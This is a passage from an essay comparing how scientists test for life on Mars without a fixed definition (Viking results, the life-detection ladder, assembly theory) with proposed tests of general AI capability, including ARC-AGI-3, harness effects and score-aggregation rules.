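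Benner, Schulze-Makuch and colleagues (2025), in *Viking Mars, Now 50 Years Old, Still Needs a Scientific Analysis*, think scientists dismissed life too early. They suggest that Martian microbes make oxygen by photosynthesis and store it for later use, because there is so little in the air. This could explain why a second Viking experiment found that soil released oxygen when the lander moistened it. Most of the results fit either account:

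| Viking result | If microbes caused it | If chemicals caused it |
|---|---|---|
| Gas from the nutrients | Microbes consumed them | Hypochlorite reacted with them |
| Almost no gas after heating to 160 °C | Heat killed the microbes | Heat destroyed the hypochlorite |
| Less gas after heating to about 50 °C | Heat killed some of the microbes | Heat destroyed some of the hypochlorite |
| No gas after 141 Martian days in storage | The microbes died | The hypochlorite decayed |
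| Oxygen from moistened soil | Microbes had stored it | Cosmic rays had released it from perchlorate, and the soil had trapped it |

The storage result is the least certain part of the chemical account, because nobody has reproduced it in the laboratory. McKay and colleagues think hypochlorite could well decay under those conditions, but admit the details are poorly known. The oxygen result is a problem for the biological account, because about half of the oxygen still appeared after the soil had spent three and a half hours at 145 °C.

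The chemical explanation seems better overall. Phoenix found perchlorate in the soil independently of Viking, whereas nobody has independent evidence of oxygen-storing microbes. Benner and colleagues say that they have proved nothing and want to restart the debate. As McKay and colleagues point out, the chemical explanation does not show that Mars is lifeless.

### Why meeting the criterion wasn't enough

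An operational definition specifies which procedure and which result decide whether a word applies. Martian soil gave off gas when fresh and much less after heating. If "contains life" had simply meant producing that result, the soil would have contained life. Few scientists accepted that conclusion, because they had regarded the gas as evidence of living cells, and something else could have produced it.

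Levin's supporters could fairly complain that other scientists raised the standard after seeing the result. Fixing a criterion in advance stops researchers from finding reasons to call any result a success, but it protects them only against mistakes they have thought of. The heated control could rule out chemicals that survive heating but not those that heat destroys, and nobody in 1976 knew which chemicals the soil contained.

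### From a single test to a ladder and a scale

Scientists at NASA later replaced the single decisive test with a ranking of many signs. In *The Ladder of Life Detection*, Neveu, Hays and colleagues (2018) drew on previous attempts to detect life and asked how specific each of 15 features is to living things. Darwinian evolution, which NASA's definition of life requires, is at one end of the ladder with growth and reproduction. Molecules and structures that perform a function, such as DNA, come next, followed by possible building blocks, such as amino acids, and possible waste products of metabolism. Biofabrics, the layers and mounds that communities of microbes can leave in sediment, are further along.

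A feature is a strong sign of life if lifeless processes are unlikely to produce it. Amino acids are a fairly weak sign because they can form without life, even though all known organisms use them. NASA's *Life Detection Ladder* also rates how easily each feature could lead to a false positive, for example through contamination, or a false negative, where an instrument misses something that is there. It rates ease of detection too, because the strongest signs aren't always practical to look for. Evolution is a strong sign, for example, but would take too long for a lander on Mars to observe, while a test for amino acids can be done within hours.

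The ladder doesn't need a definition of life, but it relies on features of life as we know it. Wong, Bartlett and colleagues (2022) stress in *Searching for Life, Mindful of Lyfe's Possibilities* that life-detection studies depend on what researchers already think life is. An organism with no DNA or amino acids could lack several of the features the ladder lists.

The ladder helps researchers choose what to measure. *Call for a Framework for Reporting Evidence for Life Beyond Earth* (Green, Hoehler and colleagues, 2021) proposes a confidence-of-life-detection scale for reporting what they find. A possible sign of life starts at level 1 and rises to level 2 if researchers show that it didn't come from Earth. For it to rise further, they have to exclude non-living explanations and find more evidence. For a discovery on Mars, *NASA scientists propose new 'alien life evidence' scale* describes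 level 6 as confirmation by several instruments and level 7, the highest, as confirmation at different places on the planet.

The labelled-release result would probably have passed level 2, because engineers had sterilised the spacecraft with heat before launch. It would have gone no higher, because nobody had ruled out a chemical explanation. Reporting the level it reached would have been more informative than "Viking found life" or "Viking found no life".

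The steps are conventions, and other researchers might prefer different ones. A committee of the US National Academies thought universal adoption of any one scale would be difficult because it found such a range of opinion. Another problem is that researchers can exclude only the non-living explanations they know about. In 1976 they could have worked through every explanation on their list and still missed perchlorate.

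### Counting the steps needed to build a molecule

Some researchers want a sign of life that would work for any chemistry, including one unlike ours. *Identifying molecules as biosignatures with assembly theory and mass spectrometry* (Marshall, Mathis and colleagues, 2021) proposed the assembly index, which is the smallest number of joining steps needed to build a molecule from its chemical bonds when anything already built can be reused.

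The same counting works for words, with letters in place of bonds. "Banana" has an index of 4 because it can be built in four steps: n and a make "na", two copies of "na" make "nana", b and a make "ba", and "ba" and "nana" make "banana". "Planet" also has six letters, but it takes five steps because no part of it repeats.

Each extra step multiplies the number of other things that could have been built, so a molecule with a high index is very unlikely to form by chance. A single complicated molecule might still be an accident, but many identical copies would suggest that something was making it repeatedly. In Marshall and colleagues' model of random assembly, a molecule with an index between 15 and 20 would turn up about once in 10²³ molecules, roughly the number in three grams of water.

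The researchers then tested the idea on real samples. A mass spectrometer can break molecules into fragments, and complex molecules tend to produce more kinds of fragment. For more than 100 known molecules, the number of fragment types correlated with the index at 0.89, so they could estimate the index without knowing a molecule's structure. They analysed bacteria, yeast, beer and whisky, along with lifeless samples such as granite, quartz and mixtures from experiments on the origin of life. They also analysed some samples without knowing what they were, including a piece of a meteorite.

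Only material produced by living things scored above about 15. Some of the whisky and a sample of bay sediment scored lower, although organisms had made or altered both, so a low score doesn't rule out life. Complex molecules can also outlast the organisms that made them, and chemists can synthesize them, so a high score doesn't show that the sample is alive.

Later work has challenged the threshold. *Molecular assembly indices of mineral heteropolyanions* calculates that clusters of atoms in two rare minerals, ewingite and ilmajokite, have indices as high as 21, although they form without life. Uthamacumaran, Abrahão and colleagues (2024), in *On the salient limitations of the methods of assembly theory*, criticise the theory's methods and the way it classifies molecules as signs of life.

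Supporters have continued to develop the method. Rutter, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Molecular assembly as a universal biosignature measurable by mass spectrometry*, still give a threshold of about 15. They trained a program to estimate the index from simpler measurements, such as those that missions to Titan and Europa may make. They stress that the number of copies matters as well as the index. Requiring many copies doesn't seem to exclude the minerals, because a crystal repeats the same unit, so even a small grain contains a huge number of copies.

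Supporters could raise the threshold above 21, but they would miss more living things, and another mineral might exceed the new limit. They could also apply the index only to organic molecules, as the 2021 measurements mostly did, but it would no longer work for every kind of chemistry. A more modest use of the index seems reasonable. *Science Objectives for Flagship-Class Mission Concepts*, which discusses a search for life on Saturn's moon Enceladus, describes it as most powerful when researchers also know which chemical reactions are possible there.

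### What lets these tests work without a definition

Tests for life can work without a definition if researchers have three things:

- samples they know to be lifeless, to use as negative controls
- several independent lines of evidence
- a stated rival explanation for each piece of evidence

Negative controls show how often a test gives a positive result when there is no life. Suppose the chance of life at some site is 1%, and a test detects life 90% of the time when it is there. If the test also gives a positive result at 5% of lifeless sites, a positive result raises the chance of life to only about 15%. If that false positive rate is 0.1% instead, the chance rises to about 90%. Viking's scientists couldn't know this rate for Mars, because they had only been able to test soils from Earth. The controls for the assembly index had a similar gap, as the two rare minerals showed.

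A second line of evidence can make up for a weak test. If another test with the same 5% false positive rate is also positive, the chance of life rises from 15% to about 77%. But this assumes the two tests don't give false positives for the same reason. On Mars, perchlorate could explain both the carbon dioxide and the oxygen, so two positive results from Viking were only slightly stronger evidence of life than one.

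Once researchers have stated a rival explanation, they can work out what to check next. Some of Viking's scientists suspected that ultraviolet light from the Sun had made the soil reactive. If so, soil that had been in the dark for a long time shouldn't have reacted. The second lander therefore pushed a rock aside shortly after sunrise and collected the soil underneath. This soil also gave off gas, which counted against the ultraviolet explanation but didn't show that microbes were responsible.

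To choose controls for a test, researchers only need to agree about clear cases. Everyone accepts that bacteria are alive and granite isn't, so researchers can check a test on both without deciding whether viruses are alive. Viruses need cells to copy them, so finding one on Mars would be excellent evidence of life, whether or not the virus itself was alive.

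## What could a test of general capability look like?

Researchers have few undisputed cases on which to check a test of general intelligence, so the results depend heavily on which problems they choose and how they combine the scores. They have proposed four main kinds of test:

| Kind of test | What it samples | How it scores | Latest result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | Typed conversation | How often judges take the machine for a person | GPT-4.5: 73% (2025) |
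| Human test battery | Ten areas of human ability | Average over the areas, with a well-educated adult as the standard | GPT-5: 57% (2025) |
| Ability profile | Ten mental faculties | Percentage of a human sample that the system beats, for each faculty | Invented examples only (2026) |
| Unfamiliar problems | Puzzle games without instructions | Number of actions compared with people | GPT-6 Astra: 62.7% or 99.9% (2026) |

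### Passing for a person

In 1950 the mathematician Alan Turing suggested replacing the question of whether machines can think with a game. A judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine, then has to decide which is the person. According to *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026), Turing chose this practical substitute because the underlying concept was hard to define.

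An advantage of the game is that nobody can prepare answers to a known list of questions, because the judge can raise any subject and makes up the questions after engineers have built the machine. But a judge who only makes small talk will test few of the machine's abilities.

In the study that Chen and colleagues cite, judges picked GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time. They would have picked it about half the time if they had been unable to tell it from a person, so something in its messages must have seemed more human to them than what the people wrote. The result therefore depends on what judges expect a person to sound like as well as on what the machine can do.

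Some abilities count against a machine in this game. If it multiplied two ten-digit numbers instantly, the judge would know it wasn't a person. Passing shows that a machine can hold an ordinary conversation, but not that it can learn a new job or plan a project. AGI Society compares Astra with proposed tests of general intelligence, but for this test it cites only evidence from earlier GPT models.

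### Tests designed for people

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and strong as those of a well-educated adult. It takes ten areas of ability from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of human abilities, and adapts psychologists' tests for machines. Each area, such as reasoning, counts for 10% of the total score.

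GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%. Hendrycks and colleagues found that AI systems did well in areas that rely on knowledge but had serious weaknesses elsewhere, especially in storing long-term memories. Both models are older than Astra, so these scores are weak evidence about the best systems of late 2026.

A score of 100% would be strong evidence of breadth, because it requires full marks in every area. Lower scores are harder to interpret. For example, a system could get 90% with full marks in nine areas and no ability to store long-term memories. It could explain a contract to a colleague on Monday and not remember the conversation on Tuesday.

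Hendrycks and colleagues gave the areas equal weight to prioritise breadth, but the effect of equal weighting depends on how one divides the areas. If they had split long-term memory storage into two areas, making eleven in all, the same system would have scored 82%.

The tests may also measure something different in machines than in people, a problem known as measurement invariance. Aguilera Briones points out that a century of work on human tests has made the procedures repeatable but doesn't show that they measure the same property in a machine. For example, Burnell and colleagues note that a question about historical events no longer tests a system's memory if the system can search the internet.

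### Comparing abilities with a sample of people

Google DeepMind's first framework, *Levels of AGI* (2023), separated breadth from level of performance. As Aguilera Briones describes it, the levels run from emerging through competent, expert and virtuoso to superhuman, and each can apply to a narrow or a general system. The framework placed the leading language models of the time at "Emerging AGI", the lowest general level. It graded autonomy separately. It described what a good set of tests would need but did not supply one.

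Burnell and colleagues' 2026 framework is more specific about testing. Eight of its ten faculties are basic ones:

- perception
- generation, which includes speech and movement
- attention
- learning
- memory
- reasoning
- metacognition, or monitoring one's own thinking
- executive functions, such as planning

The other two faculties, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of these. For each faculty, testers would use several tasks that developers haven't seen, and an independent party would check the tasks and the results.

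People would do the same tasks as the AI system, with the same instructions and tools. Burnell and colleagues want a demographically representative sample of adults who have at least finished upper secondary school, because real-world tasks often need knowledge people gain through education. The sample affects the result, since a system might beat half of all adults at a reasoning task but only 40% of those who finished upper secondary school.

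The result is a profile showing what percentage of the sample the system beats on each of the ten faculties. Burnell and colleagues say that a system above the median on all ten matches at least 50% of the sample. This is true of each faculty separately, but not of all ten together. If people's scores followed a bell curve and every pair of faculties correlated at 0.5, a system exactly at the median on every faculty would beat only about one person in eleven on all ten.

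For the same reason, only about one person in eleven would be above the median on every faculty. Burnell and colleagues think a system that lags behind humans in even one faculty clearly can't match the generality of human intelligence. If lagging behind means being below the median, most people wouldn't match it either. It would be fairer to compare how uneven the system's profile is with how uneven actual people's profiles are.

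Nobody has yet published such a profile of a real system, and the three in the proposal are hypothetical. Burnell and colleagues say that good tests are especially scarce for metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition. They stress that even a good profile can't replace testing a system on the work someone wants it to do.

### Games without instructions

Chollet tests systems on problems they haven't prepared for. He co-founded the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the ARC-AGI tests. The first two versions consist of puzzles with coloured grids. The test-taker sees a few examples of one grid turning into another, and must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid.

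The third version, which came out in March 2026, consists of 135 turn-based games, described in the foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). On each turn, the player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours and presses a key, selects a cell or undoes a move. Nobody tells the player what the keys do or how to win. Later levels combine ideas from earlier ones.

The games contain no words, numbers or cultural symbols. The designers tried to make each game different from the others. They considered two games too similar if one program could solve both and was at least 50% shorter than two separate programs combined. They published 25 easier games as a demonstration and kept the other 110, which are harder and work differently, private for testing.

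A system's score on each level it completes is the square of the ratio of the human baseline to the system's number of actions. A system that needs twice as many actions as the baseline gets 25%. The score for a game is a weighted average of its level scores, with later levels counting for more.

Squaring the ratio can change which system scores higher. Suppose a game has five levels, and the first counts for 1/15 of the score, the second for 2/15, and so on up to 5/15. One system completes all five but always needs twice the baseline number of actions, so it gets 25%. Another matches the baseline on the first three levels and then gets stuck, so it gets 40%. Without the squaring, the slower system would win by 50% to 40%. The foundation squares the ratio to penalise systems that try moves blindly, which is reasonable, but a system that finishes the game has arguably understood more of it.

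The game score counts only actions, not internal computation, so a system can consider thousands of possible moves before making one, as *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) notes. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) equates efficiency in actions with efficiency in learning. The number of actions reflects how much experience a system needed, but Chollet's formula also accounts for built-in knowledge, which the game score can't do.

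### What counts as human level?

The foundation says that humans can solve 100% of the games. Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation considered a game for inclusion only if at least two of them completed it. So each game can be solved by some people, but a typical person may not be able to solve them all.

The baseline for each level is roughly the median number of actions taken by the people who completed it. It excludes people who gave up, and about half of those who finished needed more actions than the baseline. A typical person would therefore probably score well below 100%, and a system that scores 60% might do better or worse than that person. Reporting individual people's total scores, as Burnell and colleagues' framework does for each faculty, would make the comparison clearer.

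People and machines may also have different incentives. The human participants got a fixed fee plus five dollars for each game they solved, and nothing for using fewer actions. Someone who wanted to solve more games in a 90-minute session had a reason to save time, even if that meant taking more actions.

The foundation also changed the baseline soon after the test came out. According to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, the baseline was originally the second-best of the ten players. The April version of the paper uses the median, with a small bonus for beating it. Gemini 3.1 Pro led the first published scores with 0.37%, ahead of Opus 4.6 with 0.25%, but in April Opus led by 0.50% to 0.40%. The easier baseline can't fully explain the new scores, because GPT 5.4's fell from 0.26% to 0.20%. The order hardly matters when scores are this low, but the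 new baseline shows that "human level" depends partly on the testers' choice.

Researchers also disagree about what low scores mean. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* argues that performance depends on perception rather than planning. The foundation disagrees that perception is the limiting factor, because a model solved one game almost perfectly once researchers gave it software with a suitable strategy. The model could therefore read that game's grid well enough, but other games may be harder to read. If perception is the main problem, a low score is weaker evidence of poor reasoning.

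### The model or the model with its harness?

Astra's scores of 62.7% and 99.9% came from the same private games but from different harnesses. A harness is the software around a model that feeds it the test, keeps its memory and passes on its actions. ARC Prize ran Astra with two harnesses and with different amounts of reasoning:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
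|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

The harness affected Astra's score much more than reasoning effort did. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored 34 points higher with no reasoning effort in the Provider Adapter than with maximum effort in the standard harness.

In the standard harness, a model can carry forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between turns and compresses older parts of a long conversation. The human participants could remember what they had been thinking, so in this respect the Provider Adapter is closer to their conditions.

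The same issue had come up in July. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 7.8% officially but 38.3% when OpenAI used two settings that preserve reasoning and compress old material. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes the gain as a tripling, but those figures show a nearly fivefold gain, so the two reports may not cover the same games.

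Chollet responded that he objects to harnesses built for the benchmark or containing knowledge about its format, but accepts general settings available to every customer. An experiment with Opus 4.6 shows why this distinction matters. Researchers at Duke University built a harness while working with a few of the public games. It raised the model's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one public game, but the score on another game stayed at 0%. The harness evidently contained a strategy that worked for some games and not for others.

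The Provider Adapter is acceptable by Chollet's standard, so the 99.9% is a real result for Astra combined with OpenAI's memory features. The 62.7% is more useful for comparing models from different companies. Astra's 99.9% is not comparable with GPT-5.6 Sol's official 7.8%, because only the 7.8% comes from the standard harness. TNW admits that its own coverage compared the two.

Burnell and colleagues think testers should usually evaluate the whole system, because companies often don't disclose how its parts work and customers use them together. They accept that this makes a model's intelligence depend on its harness, as if a person became more intelligent by picking up a calculator. Barack and Jaegle's example of the student raised the same difficulty. Testers don't have to decide where the intelligence is, as long as they name the whole system when they report a result and give people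 the same tools. ARC Prize also tested Astra in a harness that let it write and run its own programs. Astra built maze solvers and tools to predict guards' movements. The human participants had no such tools, so ARC Prize treats this as a result for the model and its tools combined.

With the Provider Adapter and maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, but it cost much more than people did. The run that scored 99.9% cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $342 each, whereas ARC Prize paid people about $13 per game they attempted, not counting bonuses. The score measures actions, not cost, so it doesn't reflect this difference.

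### How long does a problem stay unfamiliar?

AI systems took about five years to do well on the first ARC test. The winner of a 2020 competition solved about 20% of its private puzzles. Willison (2024) quotes Chollet's announcement that OpenAI's o3 had solved 75.7% of a similar set in December 2024, or 87.5% with 172 times as much computing power. The second test appeared in March 2025, and that year's best competition entry solved 24% of it. By July 2026 Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 was solving 90.4%, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*. On the third test, the best score rose from below 1% to 99.9% in about six months, although the harness also changed.

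Some of this improvement may come from preparation. *ARC-AGI-3* describes how Google's Gemini 3 correctly translated numbers into the colours of an ARC puzzle, although the prompt never mentioned ARC or gave the colours. Puzzles of this type were evidently common in its training data. A developer can also have a model generate and solve millions of similar puzzles, then train on the solutions. The format is then familiar to the model, even if none of the private puzzles were among them.

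The evidence on Opus 5 is more mixed. It scored 30.2% on ARC-AGI-3, almost four times the previous official record, which ARC Prize attributes to stronger logical reasoning. But its gain over its predecessor, Opus 4.8, was much smaller on Witness, a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning. Opus 5 stated the hidden rules of one game before making a move, but it did worse than Opus 4.8 when a game combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning thinks this pattern is consistent with training on similar games, though his test can't show what data Anthropic used.

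A narrow program can also do well on games like these. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) reports that the winner of a 2025 preview scored 12.58% with an image-processing network that learned by trial and error. The network couldn't write a letter or explain a recipe, but it scored far higher than the leading language models did when the full test came out. The games and scoring weren't identical, so the scores aren't strictly comparable.

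A very high score on ARC-AGI-3 shows that a system can work out the rules of unfamiliar puzzle games, which is more than most tests of knowledge can show. It doesn't show that the system can cope with an unfamiliar office or kitchen. ARC Prize says it isn't claiming Astra is AGI, because the games are predictable and have fixed goals, unlike much of the real world.

### How the scoring rule picks a winner

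Suppose three systems take tests in four areas. A is excellent in three areas and very poor in the fourth, while C is equally good in all four.

| System | Scores | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95, 95, 95, 10 | 73.75 | 54.1 | 10 |
| B | 70, 70, 70, 50 | 65 | 64.4 | 50 |
| C | 60, 60, 60, 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 |

A different system scores highest under each rule. The arithmetic mean, or ordinary average, reflects the idea that a general system succeeds at a large share of problems. Under this rule, A's strengths can make up for its weakness, just as a company might accept a brilliant engineer who can't give a talk.

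The geometric mean is the fourth root of the product of the four scores. It reflects the idea that a general system should be balanced as well as capable. Doubling A's weakest score from 10 to 20 would raise its geometric mean by about ten points, whereas raising one of its 95s to 100 would add less than one. A developer who wanted a higher score would therefore work on the system's weaknesses. But a single zero makes the result zero, so a system with perfect scores in nine areas and zero in the tenth would rank no higher than one that scored zero in all ten.

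The minimum reflects the idea that a general system must have no serious gap. This is sensible for an assistant that works alone, because one missing ability could ruin the whole job. But the result depends entirely on one test, so an error in that test matters a great deal. The minimum can also fall if someone splits a test into smaller ones. If C's fourth test was half spelling and half grammar, its score of 60 could become a 90 and a 30.

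These rules also give different results for Astra. The arithmetic mean of its scores for mathematics (97.6%), computer use (72.6%), office automation (41.4%) and ARC-AGI-3 is 68.6% if ARC-AGI-3 is run with the standard harness and 77.9% if it is run with the Provider Adapter. The minimum is 41.4% either way. These comparisons assume that a percentage means the same thing on each test, but Astra's lower score on office automation may only mean that the test is harder.

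### Which definitions can settle a dispute?

Aguilera Briones proposes criteria for judging whether a definition of AGI can settle public claims. He rates it as low, partial or high on five questions:

- Does it lead to a test on whose result competent people would agree?
- Does it require success across a broad set of areas fixed in advance, or in conditions the system hasn't prepared for?
- Does it make clear whether the system has to set its own goals?
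- Does it specify the standard, such as the median adult or an expert?
- Does the same rule give comparable results over time?

He separately records who wrote the definition, who gains from the result, who certifies success and who can revise the rules. He doesn't combine the ratings into a total because that would hide the differences between definitions.

The definition by Hendrycks and colleagues and the one behind the ARC tests both get high ratings on the first, second and fourth questions and partial ratings on the others. *Levels of AGI* gets high ratings for breadth and for its position on autonomy, but partial ones elsewhere. The lowest ratings go to the popular idea that a system is an AGI if it outperforms people at many tasks, because the person making the claim can choose the tasks after seeing the results. Aguilera Briones did all the ratings himself, and he says independent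 reviewers still need to try the method.

His criteria reveal a common ambiguity. Calling a system an AGI because it beats a well-educated adult at many tasks sounds like using the comparison Hendrycks and colleagues make, but they require the system to match the adult in every area. A system could beat a lawyer at drafting, translation and arithmetic and still fail their test because it can't remember last week's case.

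The high rating for the first question seems too generous for the definition behind the ARC tests. ARC Prize defines AGI as a system that can learn every skill people can learn, and just as efficiently. ARC-AGI-3 has a clear condition for success, and Astra came very close to the maximum with one harness, but ARC Prize still doesn't call Astra an AGI. That caution is justified, but it means that even a definite test result doesn't settle whether a system meets the definition. Someone would still need to ask which other skills the system had to learn.

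ARC-AGI-3's history also supports the partial rating for stability. The foundation changed the human baseline within weeks and later began reporting scores from a second harness, after OpenAI complained about the first. OpenAI had an interest in a more favourable set-up, but an interest doesn't make a proposal wrong, as Aguilera Briones says of definitions. The main risk is that people will compare scores from before and after a change as if the rules had stayed the same.

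### A design that depends less on the chosen tasks

No test can avoid choosing tasks, but testers can limit how much any one choice affects the result. For example, people who don't work for the developer could write the problems after the system has been trained. A testing organisation could pick several hundred adults at random from many countries and occupations and ask each for a few problems they had recently faced, along with a way to check a solution. The developer couldn't train the system on these problems beforehand, and nobody could choose them to suit a particular system.

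The organisation would need new problems each time, because developers could prepare for the old ones. It could also give each new set to an older system and a new sample of people, to avoid mistaking easier problems for progress. If the unchanged older system's score rose from 50% to 60%, the new set would probably be easier.

A computer could generate the problems instead. AGI Society mentions such a test by Hernández-Orallo and Dowe, which uses interactive environments and can test agents that work at different speeds. This removes the bias of individual writers, but somebody still has to design the generator, and different generators will favour different environments, much as different reference machines do in Legg and Hutter's measure.

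Testers would learn more from the results if they rated the difficulty of each problem. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues plot success against difficulty, which shows how a system's performance changes as problems get harder. Testers could also rate problems on several general scales, such as how much specialist knowledge a problem needs and how far ahead one has to plan. Organising a wedding and moving house are different tasks, but both might get a 2 for specialist knowledge and a 4 for planning.

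If a system solves almost everything up to level 3 on planning and almost nothing above it, testers can predict that it will struggle with a house move even if nobody has tested it on one. They can check the method by holding back a third of the problems and predicting the results from the ratings. If the predictions are poor, the scales must be missing something that matters. For instance, human raters might give folding a towel a low difficulty rating because people find it easy, although it could be very hard for a robot.

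Testers should also record how a system improves with practice, because a final score alone doesn't show where it started. Suppose one system solves 70% of a new kind of problem at the first attempt and 72% after ten rounds of feedback, while another goes from 30% to 85%. The first is better for one-off jobs and the second for work repeated every day.

*ARC-AGI-3* offers a useful way to separate learning from carrying out a plan. For each game, the foundation estimates the fewest actions that someone who already knows the rules would need. If that number is 40 and a new player needs 100, the extra 60 are roughly the number she needed to learn the game. One could calculate the same difference for machines and also record their computing costs.

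Finally, testers could publish the results under several sets of weights. Suppose a system scores 90 on office tasks, 40 on housework and 50 on caring for others, while a typical person scores 65 on each.

| Basis for the weights | Office | Housework | Care | System | Person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 60 | 65 |
| Hours of paid work | 70% | 10% | 20% | 77 | 65 |
| All daily activities | 30% | 40% | 30% | 58 | 65 |

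The system is ahead only if the weights are based on paid work. An employer and someone looking for help at home could each use the row that suits them, or calculate their own total if the testers also published the separate scores. In such a report, the testers could state how strong the evidence is instead of giving a simple yes or no, as in the confidence scale for detecting life.

Using adults' recent problems would leave out those that only children or animals face, and requiring solutions that testers can check would leave out much of what people do, such as comforting a friend. Testers would still have to decide whether a system without a body fails physical tasks or skips them. They would also have to choose the difficulty scales, the harness, the limits on time and money, and the people to compare the system with. Anyone who wants to say whether the system has general intelligence,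 not just how well it did, would also need to choose a cut-off.
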